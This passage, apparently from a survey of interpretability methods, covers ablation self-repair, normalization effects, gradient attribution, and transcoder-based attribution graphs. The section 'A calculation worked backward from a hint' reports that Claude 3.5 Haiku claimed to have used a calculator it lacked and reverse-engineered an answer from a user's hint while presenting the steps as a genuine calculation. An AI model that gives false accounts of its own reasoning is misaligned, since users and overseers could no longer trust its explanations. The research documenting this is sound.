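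In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength. They asked four models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They set these core neurons to a strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is halfway between the neuron's values for the true and false statements, and −1 is its value for the opposite statement. At each strength they measured how much a later part r (usually a neuron) supported the correct answer, and fitted

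E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

The slope γ_r reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 later parts tested. For 52 of these it was negative, so the part supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted to the responses at strengths 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each part's range. This suggests that these parts, at least, respond gradually rather than switching.

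Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a coupling already active in the intact model, but this goes further than their evidence. They studied one task in detail and chose later parts whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They could test ten heads on Wang and colleagues' name task, and seven followed the law. They also accept that normalization, a different mechanism, can cause self-repair when someone deletes a part.

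Even when a part responds linearly, its direct contribution isn't enough to predict the effect of a removal. A part with an intercept of 3 and a slope of −3 contributes 0 when the signal is at full strength and 3 when the signal is gone, like the backup in the example. Finding the slope requires an intervention, though Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict its size from how closely the core neuron's output weights matched the later part's input weights.

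### How much repair depends on size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into three terms. They removed heads that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task and measured the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. The fall in this difference is

H = D − R − B − N,

where D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the gain from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppress it less, and B is the change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers. N is whatever remains because the final normalization changed. In GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the ten highest-ranked heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other parts supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

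N is defined as the remainder, so the equation would balance whatever the model did. Gupta and colleagues got stronger evidence from a further experiment, in which they held selected responding heads at their original outputs and measured how much worse the damage became. The table gives results for three of the six Pythia models they tested.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in output | Fall with backup heads held fixed | Fall with suppressing heads also held fixed |
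|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing heads that contributed 0.80 slightly improved the output. In the largest, removing heads worsened the output by about two thirds of what they had contributed. Direct contributions therefore predicted the effect of removal better in the largest model, though still not accurately. The suppression that removal could release was about 25% of the normal logit difference in the smallest model, compared with 5% in the largest.

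The largest model's other heads changed their contributions by a net total of only 0.07, yet holding the selected responders fixed increased the damage by 0.30. A small net change therefore doesn't rule out a response that matters. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may cancel in the total, but they haven't tested this. The whole study uses sentences built from templates for one task.

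### Recomputing the normalization

Even if no head or neuron responds, removing a part can change the size of the final stream. Rushing and Nanda derived the effect for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization. If S is the original normalization factor and S′ is the factor after removal, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution.

For example, suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it shrinks the factor so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A change of about 2% in the stream's size offsets more than half of the head's contribution because normalization rescales the whole logit, not just the head's share. In the example with parts (3, 0) and (0, 4), removing the second part gives S/S′ = 5/3 and a direct change of 0, so the formula gives the increase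 of 0.4.

Whether the factor shrinks depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head in the smallest Pythia model tested, on the tokens where it contributed most, the factor shrank 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, 99% of the time when it was replaced with its average output, and always when it was replaced with zeros. For another head, in the last layer, zeroing the output could raise the logit even when the head's contribution was positive. No later part of the model could have responded to the change, so normalization must have caused the increase.

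Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens where it contributed most and divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct contribution. Before averaging, they set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1, because the averages were otherwise too extreme to interpret. They note that the number could instead mean the repair exceeds the head's whole contribution in 30% of cases, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than a precise measurement. Their introduction also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, although the calculation divides by the direct contribution.

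Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the later neurons they audited. The two numbers are compatible because the 4.5% is a share of a neuron's response, not of a removed head's contribution, and because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core signal with an opposite one instead of deleting it. Reversing the signal doesn't necessarily shrink the stream, and a strong enough reversal enlarges it. They still recommend that experiments deleting parts include a test with the normalization factor frozen.

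How well direct logit attribution matches a *direct effect* depends on which definition someone uses. McGrath and colleagues hold the normalization factor fixed, and with zeros as the replacement the two are then identical. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) instead recomputes the final normalization after subtracting the part:

DE(c) = w_t · norm(r) − w_t · norm(r − c).

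By this definition, the attributions for the attention heads of the original GPT-2 model were off by an average of 49% of the true effect's size, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The error was zero in a version fine-tuned to work without normalization. Removing normalization makes the two definitions agree, but backups can still respond, and the direct effect doesn't include their responses.

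An error in the size of a component's contribution may not matter if the aim is to find which outputs the component promotes. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared direct contributions with the effects of removal for neurons that help GPT-2 small choose an end year later than the start year. The results differed in magnitude but were otherwise essentially the same.

### Repair inside a single attention head

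Softmax can produce self-repair within one attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher masks the first token, softmax moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Masking only the second token also leaves the output at 1. Masking both sends all the weight to the third token and lowers the output to 0.

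*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have been fatal. Stopping either one alone doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them separately makes both look innocent.

Gradients have the same problem. Let a_j be token j's matching score, s_j its attention weight, and g_j the rate at which the output z changes with that weight. Then

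∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k).

Edin and colleagues prove that this gradient nearly vanishes when the tokens with significant weight all affect the output equally. If every token with a weight above ε has the same g, then for each of those tokens

|∂z/∂a_j| ≤ ε · s_j · Σ |g_j − g_k|,

where the sum covers the remaining tokens. The terms comparing the significant tokens with each other cancel, and every term left has a weight of at most ε. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 in the example, the gradient for the first score is about 0.005, although the gradient for its weight is 1. (The decisive query in the earlier comparison of CP-LRP and AttnLRP lost its credit by the same formula, but there one weight was close to 1 and left the others too small to matter.)

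Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on their thresholds for a significant weight and for similar effects. A better test is to remove the two largest scores together. In the cases they had selected, this consistently had a larger effect than the separate removals suggested.

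Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three places:

- *Softmax.* GIM divides the matching scores by 2 and recomputes the weights before taking the gradient, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the example they become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. The gradient for the first score rises to about 0.03, six times its earlier value, ignoring a constant factor.
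- *Normalization.* GIM holds the normalization factors fixed.
- *Products.* GIM halves the gradient where attention weights multiply values, queries multiply keys and gates multiply content, as AttnLRP does. This corrects the double counting that occurs when both factors depend on the same input.

The original pass through the model stays the same, and so does the output. The changes affect only how credit travels backward.

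### Why freezing can predict joint removal

Ignoring a real effect of normalization can make predictions about removals more accurate. Suppose two parts each write (3, 0). Their sum is (6, 0), and dividing by its length gives a first coordinate of 1. Removing one part leaves (3, 0), which also gives 1 after normalization. The gradient is zero for both parts too. With the length frozen at 6, each part gets 0.5, and the shares add up to 1, the amount lost by removing both parts.

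In this example, freezing therefore correctly predicts the effect of removing both parts but not of removing only one. GIM's developers wanted to predict the effects of removing many parts at once, so freezing fits their aim. They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which replaces parts with values from another prompt instead of zeros. This probably changes the stream's size less, making a frozen factor more accurate.

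The table gives scores for rankings of the connections between components. Each score is averaged over many numbers of kept connections. A score of 1 matches the full model, and leaving out connections that oppose the answer can raise it above 1.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average of all eleven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |
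| Integrated Gradients on inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| Ordinary gradients | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Replacing one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | not tested |
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Replacing one connection at a time measures each connection's individual effect directly. This method did much worse than GIM in both Qwen tests, though slightly better on GPT-2. Accurate measurements of individual effects can therefore be a poor guide to which group of connections a model needs.

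On the benchmark's other measure, the distance from the full model's performance, GIM and Integrated Gradients both averaged 0.07, where 0 is best. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, a distinction that doesn't affect this measure because it ranks connections by the absolute size of their scores. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the first measure, far above GIM, though it learns its rankings from many prompts.

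To see which changes mattered, Edin and colleagues left out each one and repeated their deletion tests on token rankings. These are the averages of their results over five models and six datasets:

| Version | Fall after replacing top tokens (higher is better) | Fall after replacing bottom tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
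| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Two of GIM's three changes, both borrowed from earlier methods, account for most of its benefit. The softmax change, which is new to GIM, adds little on average, though Edin and colleagues conclude that all three contribute meaningfully. The softmax change might matter more for ranking connections, but they didn't run this comparison there.

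Edin and colleagues also question whether one should always estimate joint effects. If an intervention changes only one of several redundant attention scores, the right effect to predict is that score's individual effect. GIM assumes that all the interacting scores change together, an assumption they call naive. Halving at products is similarly crude, because a component may feed mostly into the query and hardly into the key.

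### Direct, indirect and total effects

*Causal mediation analysis* separates what a cause does by itself from what it does through other variables. McGrath and colleagues apply it to a model's parts. With losses counted as positive, the three effects are:

- The *total effect* is the loss from removing a part and letting everything else respond.
- The *direct effect* is the loss from removing the part while everything else stays as it was.
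- The *indirect effect* is the loss from keeping the part but making everything else behave as if the part were gone.

For the main part with a backup, the total effect is 0 and the direct effect is 3. Keeping the main part while forcing the backup to act raises the output from 3 to 6, so the indirect effect is −3. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect because the two parts' outputs are added together.

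*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) uses "indirect" in another sense. It leaves out normalization and writes the logits as W(a + R(a)), where a is a head's output, R(a) is the later computation and W is the matrix that produces logits. It calls W·a the direct effect and W·R(a) the indirect effect. In the backup example, W·R(a) is 0 because the backup adds nothing while the main part is present. This term is a contribution to the output on one run, whereas the −3 comes from comparing two runs.

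When the effects of the paths don't add, the share assigned to each path depends on the order in which we switch them. For example, removing the part (3, 0) changes the output directly, by setting the first coordinate to 0, and indirectly, by shortening the vector from 5 to 4 before normalization.

| | Length 5, as with the part | Length 4, as without it |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate is 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
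| First coordinate is 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Changing the coordinate first lowers the output by 0.6, and changing the length then does nothing, so the split is 0.6 direct and 0 indirect. Changing the length first raises the output by 0.15, and changing the coordinate then lowers it by 0.75, so the split is 0.75 direct and −0.15 indirect. If we measure both effects from the original run, they are 0.6 and −0.15, which sum to 0.45, or 0.15 less than the total. The missing 0.15 is an interaction, and the model's arithmetic doesn't assign it to either path.

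*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions also affect the results of activation patching. The measured effect includes terms that depend on the states of other components, although researchers often treat it as the effect of the prompt through only the component they replaced. In GPT-2's circuit for the indirect-object task, patching either missed components that matter only under certain conditions or overstated their importance.

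The backup pair shows how both errors can occur. Removing either part from the intact model has no effect, so each seems useless. But if both parts are missing, restoring either one raises the output by 3, so the two effects add up to 6, twice the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that changing the estimator or the unit of analysis doesn't reliably remove the interactions, because each remedy fails in predictable ways.

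The right number depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Number that answers it |
|---|---|
| How much did this part add to the logit on this run? | Direct contribution |
| What would change without this part if the rest of the model could respond? | Removal effect, or total effect |
| What would change without this part if later parts kept their outputs? | Direct effect, with the final normalization recomputed |
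| What would change without a whole group of parts? | Joint removal effect |
| How should parts that can replace each other share the credit? | Shapley value, for a chosen definition of absence |

No single set of scores can be added up to predict the effect of every removal. For the two parts that each write (3, 0), scores of 0 correctly predict the effect of removing either part alone, while scores of 0.5 correctly predict the effect of removing both. GIM's scores are closer to those that predict joint removal, so they are more useful for choosing a group of parts to keep or remove than for predicting the effect of removing one part.

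## Attribution graphs with attention held fixed

A list of scores for tokens or heads leaves out the intermediate steps. An *attribution graph* includes them by decomposing both the output and the intermediate quantities behind it, which breaks one prediction into thousands of small exact sums. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

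### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues wanted steps that people could understand and considered neurons unsuitable because many respond to several unrelated concepts. They replaced the feed-forward layers with a *transcoder*, a second network trained to predict a layer's output from its input. It has many more units than the layer, but its training penalizes activity, so only a few units are active on any token. These units are called *features*, and many match a recognizable concept, such as a sport or the last digit of a number. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already traced circuits using a separate transcoder for each layer.

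The procedure has five steps:

1. *Train the transcoder.* Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. Their largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.
2. *Add error terms.* For the prompt under study, they subtract the transcoder's prediction for each feed-forward layer from the layer's real output and add the difference back as a constant.
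3. *Freeze attention and normalization* at their values on this prompt.
4. *Compute the edges.* An edge is one feature's linear contribution to another feature or to a logit.
5. *Prune.* They keep the features and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and cuts the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

The error terms are necessary because the transcoder only approximates the feed-forward layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced those layers in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, without error terms, the model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had picked prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. With the error terms, the outputs match exactly.

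The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a source has an activation of 2, a head copies it forward with an attention weight of 0.9, and the target reads the result with a strength of 3. Then w is 2.7 and the edge is 5.4. Apart from constants, the edges into a feature add up to its input, the number that the feature compares with its threshold to decide whether to activate.

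This exactness doesn't depend on how good the transcoder is. If a feed-forward layer adds 10 in some direction and two features account for 6 and 3 of it, the error term is 1. If the features accounted for nothing, the error term would be 10 and the sum would still be exact. The error term is also frozen, so no credit passes through it to the tokens that produced it. In one graph for the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. When Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

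The graph is therefore exact about the substitute model on one prompt. Whether it also describes the original model is an empirical question.

### Tests in the original model

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn from the original model and measured the change in every downstream feature. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence computed from the graph was 0.72. They compared absolute values, so the result shows that the graphs are fairly accurate about which features affect each other, but not whether they get the direction of the effect right.

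When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute and in the original, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer. They suspect that the frozen normalization partly causes this, because the substitute can't rescale its residual stream after a change.

These tests also froze the original model's attention. The direct edges were therefore almost certain to pass, because a change to one feature reaches the next through the same fixed weights that produced the edge. The informative result is whether later features respond as expected. Because attention is frozen, the tests also can't detect effects a feature has by changing where a head attends.

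Individual cases can still be persuasive. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, though by the same logic it should have added 6 and 6 and answered 92.

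### "Sally" because of "Sally"

In the example with the edge of 5.4, suppose another word in the prompt raised the attention weight from 0.1 to 0.9. Without that word, the edge would be 0.6. The word is responsible for 4.8 of the 5.4, but the graph has no edge from it to the target for this effect.

For some prompts, this missing effect is what a researcher most wants to explain. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", so it explains the answer only by the word's earlier appearance. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this behaviour in toy transformers, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is a step backward in this respect.

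The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question. Asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to features on and just after the letter B in the prompt. It doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C. Ameisen and colleagues report that freezing attention made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) kept the convention, freezing the same quantities to trace circuits in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text.

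### Giving credit to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took up the missing half of the problem. A head's matching score is the product of a query and a key, so if the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, one can multiply the product out:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + terms for constants and errors.

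Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Features at the query position have activations a_i and directions f_i, and those at the key position have activations b_j and directions g_j. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and the head's weight for that pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

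These *query-key attributions* decompose the score exactly, and they assign credit to each pair of features, whereas AttnLRP and UNPACK divide it between query and key. The list of pairs is long, because 200 active features at each position make 40,000 pairs for every head. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and read the largest.

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head mattered to the answer. For an edge between a source feature at position p_s and a target feature at position p_t one layer later, the *head loading* of head h is

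a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t),

where v_s and v_t are the features' directions, O_h V_h is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, and the last factor is its attention weight. The head loadings add up to the part of the edge that passes through attention.

The formula covers one layer at a time. If features lie five layers apart and each layer has ten heads, a signal can pass through one of the heads or skip them all at each layer, which gives 11⁵ or about 161,000 routes, not counting the positions it might visit. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, which describe the residual stream as a sum of features. Edges through the feed-forward layers then rely on gradients and are no longer linear, so they are less exact and may hold only very close to the prompt in question. The researchers had tried two designs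 without this drawback, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the attributions.

### What the heads were looking for

For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the output. Their query-key attributions suggested two overlapping rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by linking first-name features to features for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

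Kamath and colleagues tested this on the heads with the highest loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where those heads computed their matching scores, so the information available for copying was unchanged. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that these features directed the heads' attention.

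They suspect they needed to steer so many heads because of self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. Freezing attention can therefore make a few heads look more decisive than they are in the running model. The same caution applies to the perturbation tests of the original graphs.

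In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried "B" forward responded to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. They responded to it somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature on option B and added it to A or C, and they report that the model's answer changed in ways that confirmed the mechanism. It is less clear how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because error terms hide the connections from the question to the "correct answer" feature.

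Which heads carry features to the answer can matter more than which features they carry. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that led to the answer drew on similar features on "banana", with no clear difference to explain the opposite answers. But different heads carried them, with one set attending to "banana" when the color fitted and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A graph with frozen attention that doesn't list heads separately would not show this mechanism.

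### Positions compete for attention

Query-key attributions explain a head's matching scores, but the attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and 1, so their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. A pair of features that adds 2 to both scores receives a large positive attribution at each position but does not change the weights. A feature can also direct attention to one position by lowering the scores of the others.

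Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, and they found some of these inhibitory effects by hand. As of July 2025, they had no automatic way to find the important ones.

With two positions, the logarithm of the ratio of the weights equals the difference between the scores. In the example, ln(0.88/0.12) is 2, which is 3 − 1. Subtracting one position's attributions from the other's therefore decomposes this log ratio exactly, and any term that the positions share cancels. But a long prompt has thousands of other positions, so someone again has to choose which one to use as the baseline.

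### The same outputs by a different mechanism

Even if attention were fully explained, an attribution graph would depend on the transcoder. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case in which a transcoder reproduces a layer's outputs by a different mechanism from the layer's own. Olah describes the note as preliminary and expresses low confidence in its claims.

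The original layer replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this correctly, with one feature for positive values of each number and another for negative values. Olah then repeated a single input, p, throughout the training data. It has 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. When it made up about 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes p and writes p as the output:

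p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

The sparsity penalty rewards this, because one active feature now does the work of three. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature gives exactly the right output for p, but it gives the wrong account of what would happen if p changed:

| First three inputs | Original layer | The memorizing feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
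| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the original layer, the first output comes entirely from the first input. The substitute computes the same output as 1 + 1 + 1 − 2, which gives equal credit to three inputs, although two of them have no effect on that output in the original layer. Both sums are exact. When the input moves away from p, other transcoder features may activate and correct the output, but a graph for p contains only the features active on p.

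Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's slopes as well as its outputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing feature but left some others slightly distorted. A transcoder might learn to meet the new objective in unintended ways. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where some slopes are probably side effects of storing many features in few neurons.

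### Circuits that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders can introduce another error, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. Ameisen and colleagues allowed this so that graphs would be shorter. For a question about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders gave a graph with a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. They acknowledged that such merging changes the causal structure and might hide real steps.

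*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) gives a case where it does. The longer LessWrong post on the same work describes a hand-built network with two layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. A single neuron in the second layer computes whether both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table, and four of them each detected one input combination with a true answer and wrote that answer directly to the output. The transcoder thus represents the second layer as computing nothing, although removing that layer's one neuron from the original network leaves it unable to compute the answer. A per-layer transcoder,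 which can't skip layers, recovered both steps of the computation.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers adds √4 = 2 units to the penalty, while four separate features add 4. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer.

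They then compared two graphs for Gemma 2 2B, which had memorized a common software license and correctly continued a list of verbs with "sell". In the graph built with per-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. In the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder, the answer seemed to come almost directly from the individual words, as if the model had only memorized the passage. Inhibiting the verb features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. This supports the per-layer account, but the researchers accept that nobody knows the true mechanism and that the cross-layer graph could be right.

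One reader objected that a shallow circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values it hadn't been trained on. The researchers replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do. As with implementation invariance, who is right depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover the outputs or the internal parts. Another reader had tried the fix the researchers considered most promising, which was to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. In an informal experiment on Qwen 3, this barely changed how active features were spread across layers, so the penalty's formula may not be the main cause.

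Attribution graphs can also be checked against a circuit that others have already mapped. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to the task in which GPT-2 small chooses an end year later than the start year. The top-ranked feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, and another had an effect only when the start year ended in 11. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues had identified promote different years depending on the start year. Features that work for a single start year look more like a lookup table than a comparison. But Goodfire chose its features from one prompt, and suggests that pooling several prompts might give a cleaner match.

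### Substitutes for attention

Researchers can also replace attention with something easier to interpret instead of freezing it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces attention layers much as transcoders replace feed-forward layers. The paper used Lorsa and transcoders to replace all the layers of a two-layer transformer and recovered the circuit for "Aunt Sally" prompts, though that model was too limited to show much else.

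OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, has since combined the two kinds of substitute in what it calls *complete replacement models*. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can now generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as nodes alongside the transcoder features, and each attention unit has a list of the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. These lists supply what was missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph without a separate analysis. However, the substitutes for attention may also be unfaithful, since a learned attention unit could copy the right information through a different mechanism from the original model's.

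A different approach is to retrain the model so that its attention is simpler, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does with GPT-2. In the retrained model, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attribution. The graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not solve a task in the same way as the original.

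### Removing features with attention free to respond

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends attribution graphs to transformers that generate images from text. It freezes the same quantities as Ameisen and colleagues do, but its removal test is stricter because it reruns the original model without holding attention fixed.

For each of 86 graphs, they removed the 30 most influential features from the original model, one at a time, and measured the effect on each of the other 29. They then compared the size of each effect with the influence computed from the graph. The table gives separate averages for graphs that explain a feature in the model's processing of the image and graphs that explain one in its processing of the prompt.

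| Graphs explaining | Rank correlation with removal effects | Share of the target's input from features |
|---|---|---|
| An image feature | 0.68 | 46% |
| A text feature | 0.55 | 84% |

Error terms supply about 30% of the total for image features and 4% for text features. The text graphs leave much less unexplained, but they predict the effects of removals less accurately. Correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 across individual graphs.

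Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph helps in choosing which features to change. Their image model tends to draw some objects in their usual color even when the prompt asks for another. For example, it may draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red along with three others, and compared ways of choosing the three. The requested color appeared in 82% of images when the three came from the graph, and in 77% when they were features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one. This difference was not statistically significant. But suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for the features active alongside red.

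## What a safety investigation needs an attribution to predict

A hypothetical model scores each possible reply by multiplying the reply's content value by a gate. The gate is 1 − 0.5m, where m is 1 if the model has inferred that the user is a minor and 0 otherwise. On this prompt the model has made that inference, so the gate is 0.5, and a reply with a content value of 4 scores 2.

Freezing the gate attributes 2 to the content and 0 to the inference about the user's age. Freezing the content turns the score into 4 − 2m, which attributes 4 to a constant and −2 to the inference. Both decompositions sum exactly to the score of 2, but only the second shows an auditor that the inference mattered.

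The second sum isn't better for every purpose. If we read each share as a prediction of what would happen without that part, both sums get some changes wrong:

| Change | Actual effect on the score | Prediction with the gate frozen | Prediction with the content frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the inference | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Set the content to zero | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Do both | −2 | −2 | +2 |

Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task first therefore applies to exact sums too. An auditor worried about age needs a sum that is correct for the first row, and can tolerate errors in the other two.

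### A calculation worked backward from a hint

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues build such graphs from a more readable substitute model, with attention frozen. In three cases, the paper compares the model's written reasoning with the graph of how the model reached its answer.

When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written reasoning, with features that computed the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a computation that is missing from the graph, such as a bias toward digits that are common in cosines.

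In the third case, the user also said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which it would next multiply by 5. The graph traced the 0.8 to the 4 in the hint and to features for dividing by 5. The model had worked backward from the user's answer while presenting its reasoning as a calculation.

The researchers checked the graph by inhibiting each group of features in the original model. Each inhibition weakened the features downstream, and suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the hint, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested, whereas in the square-root problem it always computed 8 correctly.

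Changing the hint requires no attribution and probably gives the best evidence that the hint drove the answer. The graph adds how the hint led to the answer. But because attention was frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy or to using hints were responsible. This gap matters for fixing the problem, because editing the division features would leave the tendency to follow hints in place.

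### A goal instilled by training

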